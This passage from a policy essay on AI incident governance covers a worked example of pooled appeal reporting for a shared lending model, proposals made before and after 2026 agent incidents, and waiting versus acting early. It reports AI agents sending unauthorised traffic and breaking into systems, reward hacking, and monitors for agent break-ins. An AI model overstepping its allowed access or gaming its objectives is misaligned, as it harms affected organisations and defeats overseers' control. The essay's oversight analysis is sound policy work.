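The US Congress also adopted a mechanism before the date. Companies were afraid to share what they knew about faults because they could be sued over a mistake. A law passed in October 1998 created a safe harbour, protecting honest statements about year 2000 problems from many such lawsuits. Congress acted when the failure had hardly begun, which shows that legislators can sometimes act on a forecast, at least when the cause is clear and the deadline is fixed.

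### Finding the missing mechanism for a shared model

AI has no fixed date like that, but some of its failures are simple enough to work through on paper. One is an error that a single model repeats across many institutions. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose 200 lenders use the same version of a model, each has 5,000 applicants a month, and the model wrongly refuses 2 percent of them. Each lender wrongly refuses 100 people a month, so the model harms 20,000 people a month across all the lenders. If 5 percent of those people appeal, each lender sees five cases a month.

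Suppose the previous version wrongly refused 1 percent, which led to an average of 2.5 successful appeals per lender a month. Chance alone would have produced five or more in about one month in nine. A manager who saw five would have no reason to suspect the new version, and would probably correct the five decisions and investigate no further. Across all 200 lenders, however, successful appeals would have doubled from about 500 a month to about 1,000. Random variation would normally move the old total by only about 20.

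An analyst using STPA can find the same gap without statistics. The loss is that a creditworthy person is refused credit. The developer controls which model version the lenders run, but each lender sees only its own evidence that a version is faulty, and none of that evidence reaches the developer. Without that feedback, the developer leaves the faulty version in place, which is the unsafe action. A pooled record of appeals, sorted by model version, would supply the feedback, and a threshold would determine when to halt a version.

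It needs the same parts as any other mechanism:

- *Trigger*: successful appeals against one version pass a fixed level, such as 600 in a month.
- *Authority*: a named official at a credit regulator can halt the version.
- *Deadline*: lenders report each successful appeal within a few days.
- *Duty*: the developer returns lenders to an earlier version, and lenders recheck refusals made since the release.
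- *Penalty*: fines for late or false reports, large enough to exceed what a lender saves by keeping quiet.

The duty to recheck matters most to the 19,000 people who did not appeal, whose refusals would otherwise stand.

The number of successful appeals can rise even if the error rate doesn't. If a news story about unfair lending doubled the share of people who appeal, the old version would also produce 1,000 successful appeals and reach the threshold, though it was no worse than before. The regulator could check for this by reviewing a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. If lenders refuse a fifth of applicants, a sample of 500 refusals, fewer than three per lender, would contain about 50 wrong ones under the new version and about 25 under the old.

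If "halt" meant switching the model off, a false alarm would needlessly delay all of the roughly 33,000 applications the lenders handle each day. By comparison, the faulty version wrongly refuses about 670 a day. Returning to the earlier version would avoid most of the delay and halve the errors, if the developer has kept that version available.

The record would raise other problems. Lenders would have to reveal which software they use, which their competitors would like to know, and the record would need protection even if it held no names. A lender could keep its numbers down by rejecting valid appeals. A developer could do so by giving a slightly altered model a new version number every week, so the regulator would have to group similar versions. Lenders also choose their own cut-off scores, so a fault might lie in one lender's settings instead of the model. These problems all look solvable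 with some work, but it would be better to discover how in a trial with a few lenders than after passing a national law.

### What people had proposed before July 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 allow a test of foresight, because the proposals made before OpenAI's July disclosure and the demands made after it are both on record.

| Measure | Position before July 2026 | What people demanded or proposed afterwards |
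|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | In force in California and the EU, passed in New York | Immediate disclosure, and broader definitions |
| Near misses | Researchers' proposals, but no legal duty | Mandatory reports in GovAI's plan, voluntary ones in federal guidance |
| Outside checks | Audits dropped from California's SB 53 | Independent investigations, and a White House deadline for hiring auditors |
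| Shutdown powers | SB 1047 vetoed in 2024, EU stop-button rule adopted | The AI Kill Switch Act and California's November recommendations |
| Preparing to respond | A federal plan in 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026 | Ten federal practices, including drills |

Almost nothing in the last column was a new idea. Hoefer notes that researchers had argued for years that people should learn from accidents and near misses. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani and colleagues recommended a reporting system for AI harms. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that SB 53 would draw on that report.

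But once the idea exists, someone still has to choose a mechanism that fits the failure and then get it adopted.

People foresaw this failure well. The workshop on 14 May was part of a federal plan to prepare for AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divided such incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction included reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. NIST's agenda had a panel on who is responsible for what in the era of AI agents, and one panellist worked at Hugging Face. That same month, OpenAI's engineers first noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from their own agents.

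*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the testing environments were faulty, that the models did not outsmart their developers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. If so, better forecasts would not have helped much, because the developers already had the knowledge they needed. Knight Capital also failed under an existing rule.

The choice of mechanism was weaker. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of a malfunction incident required that an AI system had caused harm, which excluded near misses. The federal guidance five months later covers them. SB 53's catastrophe threshold was also a poor fit, because legislators had paid less attention to the smaller events likely to come first. A similar but less serious incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant preceded the Three Mile Island meltdown, and a law that collects reports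 only of catastrophes will miss such warnings.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides released in May by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had a similar weakness. It warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, but OpenAI's delay in Australia showed the risk of waiting too long. A short first report followed by a fuller one would address both concerns. The slides also warned that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond, and the summer's events supported this.

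Getting the mechanism adopted was the hardest part. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. It's debatable whether the Hugging Face breach clearly raised that risk, but SB 1047's wording was much closer to what happened than SB 53's.

Opinions changed quickly after the breach. Constantin points out that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte wanted to override state AI laws for three years. By December, Trahan's revised bill and its two rivals all left stricter state laws in place, a shift that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. According to Fischer and Presta, six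 large companies also signed a White House accord in September committing them to four layers of controls and audits. These changes had more to do with politics than with new knowledge, since the main arguments were available before the breach.

Nuclear history suggests that governments may be open to ambitious safety mechanisms only briefly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work showing that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The plan failed as the Cold War set in. Hatz also describes the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw the danger before anyone had built a bomb and urged colleagues to keep their research secret, with limited success at best. Having a design ready doesn't guarantee its adoption, but people who start drafting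 only after a shock may be too late.

This test makes foresight look more reliable than it is, because it starts from a failure that happened and looks back for people who predicted it. A fair test would also count the predictions that didn't come true. In 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

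### Should lawmakers wait?

The basic difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but society does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

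Advocates of waiting argue that a legislature acting before the first incident has to guess how to define one. A bad guess can spread, as California's definition did to New York and Illinois. Companies then build their reporting systems around the definition, and officials may assume the problem is solved.

False alarms are another reason for caution. Suppose a monitor catches nearly every break-in and wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless runs. In a set like Anthropic's 141,000 runs, it would flag the four break-ins and about 1,400 harmless runs. Staff who investigate about 350 false alarms for each real one may stop looking carefully, as the Therac-25 operator did with the machine's harmless pauses. If each alarm stopped a service that hospitals or lenders needed, the monitor could do more damage than the break-ins.

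The case for acting early is strongest where the harm cannot be undone, as with deaths or the publication of a model's weights. A developer cannot recall published weights, so a rule adopted a month later is too late for that model. A wrong refusal of credit is serious, but the lender can usually reverse it and pay compensation, so learning from experience is less dangerous in that case.

UN News' *AI explained* summarises a United Nations scientific panel's "evidence dilemma": governments need reliable data before they regulate, but by the time they have enough, the technology may have moved on. Collingridge assumed that regulators who wait at least learn more about the technology. If the panel is right, they may be learning about systems that people no longer use. The panel reports that the complexity of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every few months. If it doubled every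 six months, it would increase about a thousandfold in the five years Congress took to pass the 1938 drug law.

That is a good argument against waiting for complete evidence, but it also counts against making detailed rules early, since they go out of date just as fast. The two sides agree more than they seem to if we separate the four functions. A duty to record failures is a fairly small burden, does little damage if it proves unnecessary, and produces the evidence that both sides say is missing. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several policies that would generate such evidence. Waiting for proof before collecting reports makes little sense, because most of the proof would have to come from the reports. Shutdown powers can do much more damage if officials misjudge the danger, so they need a higher standard of proof or a narrower scope.

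### Dormant powers, expiry dates and adjustable thresholds

Legislators can also act early without settling everything. They can create a *dormant power*, which exists in law but has no effect until a stated event occurs. The Kill Switch Act would work partly like this, since officials could order a shutdown only after a covered incident. Before an incident, a dormant power mostly requires preparation. The danger is that people neglect it, as when rising share prices made the stock market's first circuit breakers far too sensitive. Regular drills and a yearly check of the trigger would reduce that risk.

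A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It limits the damage from a bad definition and forces a review. Coffee objects to expiry dates in financial law because the industry can block renewal, and that objection applies here too. A possible answer is to put the expiry date only on the more intrusive powers and let the reporting duty continue. The officials reviewing those powers would then have several years of reports to judge them by. Expiry dates can also serve other purposes. In the June draft, the three-year limit on the ban on state laws would have restricted how long Congress could keep states from trying their own rules.

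*Adjustable thresholds* let an agency change the number in a rule while keeping the rule itself. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that the measure be replaceable too, which matters if training compute becomes a poor guide to what a model can do. The DNA rules are the best precedent, because officials loosened them step by step as evidence came in. Agencies should be equally able to tighten a threshold, and companies will want to know in advance what evidence would lead to either change. An agency that can change a threshold quickly could do so under pressure from the companies it regulates, so it should have to publish its reasons.

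These ideas can already be tried on another possible failure, a computer worm powered by AI. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models anyone can download could power such a worm, which spreads itself between machines and adapts its strategy as it goes. The paper calls for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents outside the largest developers. A law that addresses only those developers would miss such a worm, because anyone might be running it and the model's maker would see none of its activity. Network operators, security companies and the owners of infected machines are the most likely to notice it first. Little would be lost by opening a reporting channel to them and running an exercise to find out who would disconnect what, even if no such worm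 ever spreads.
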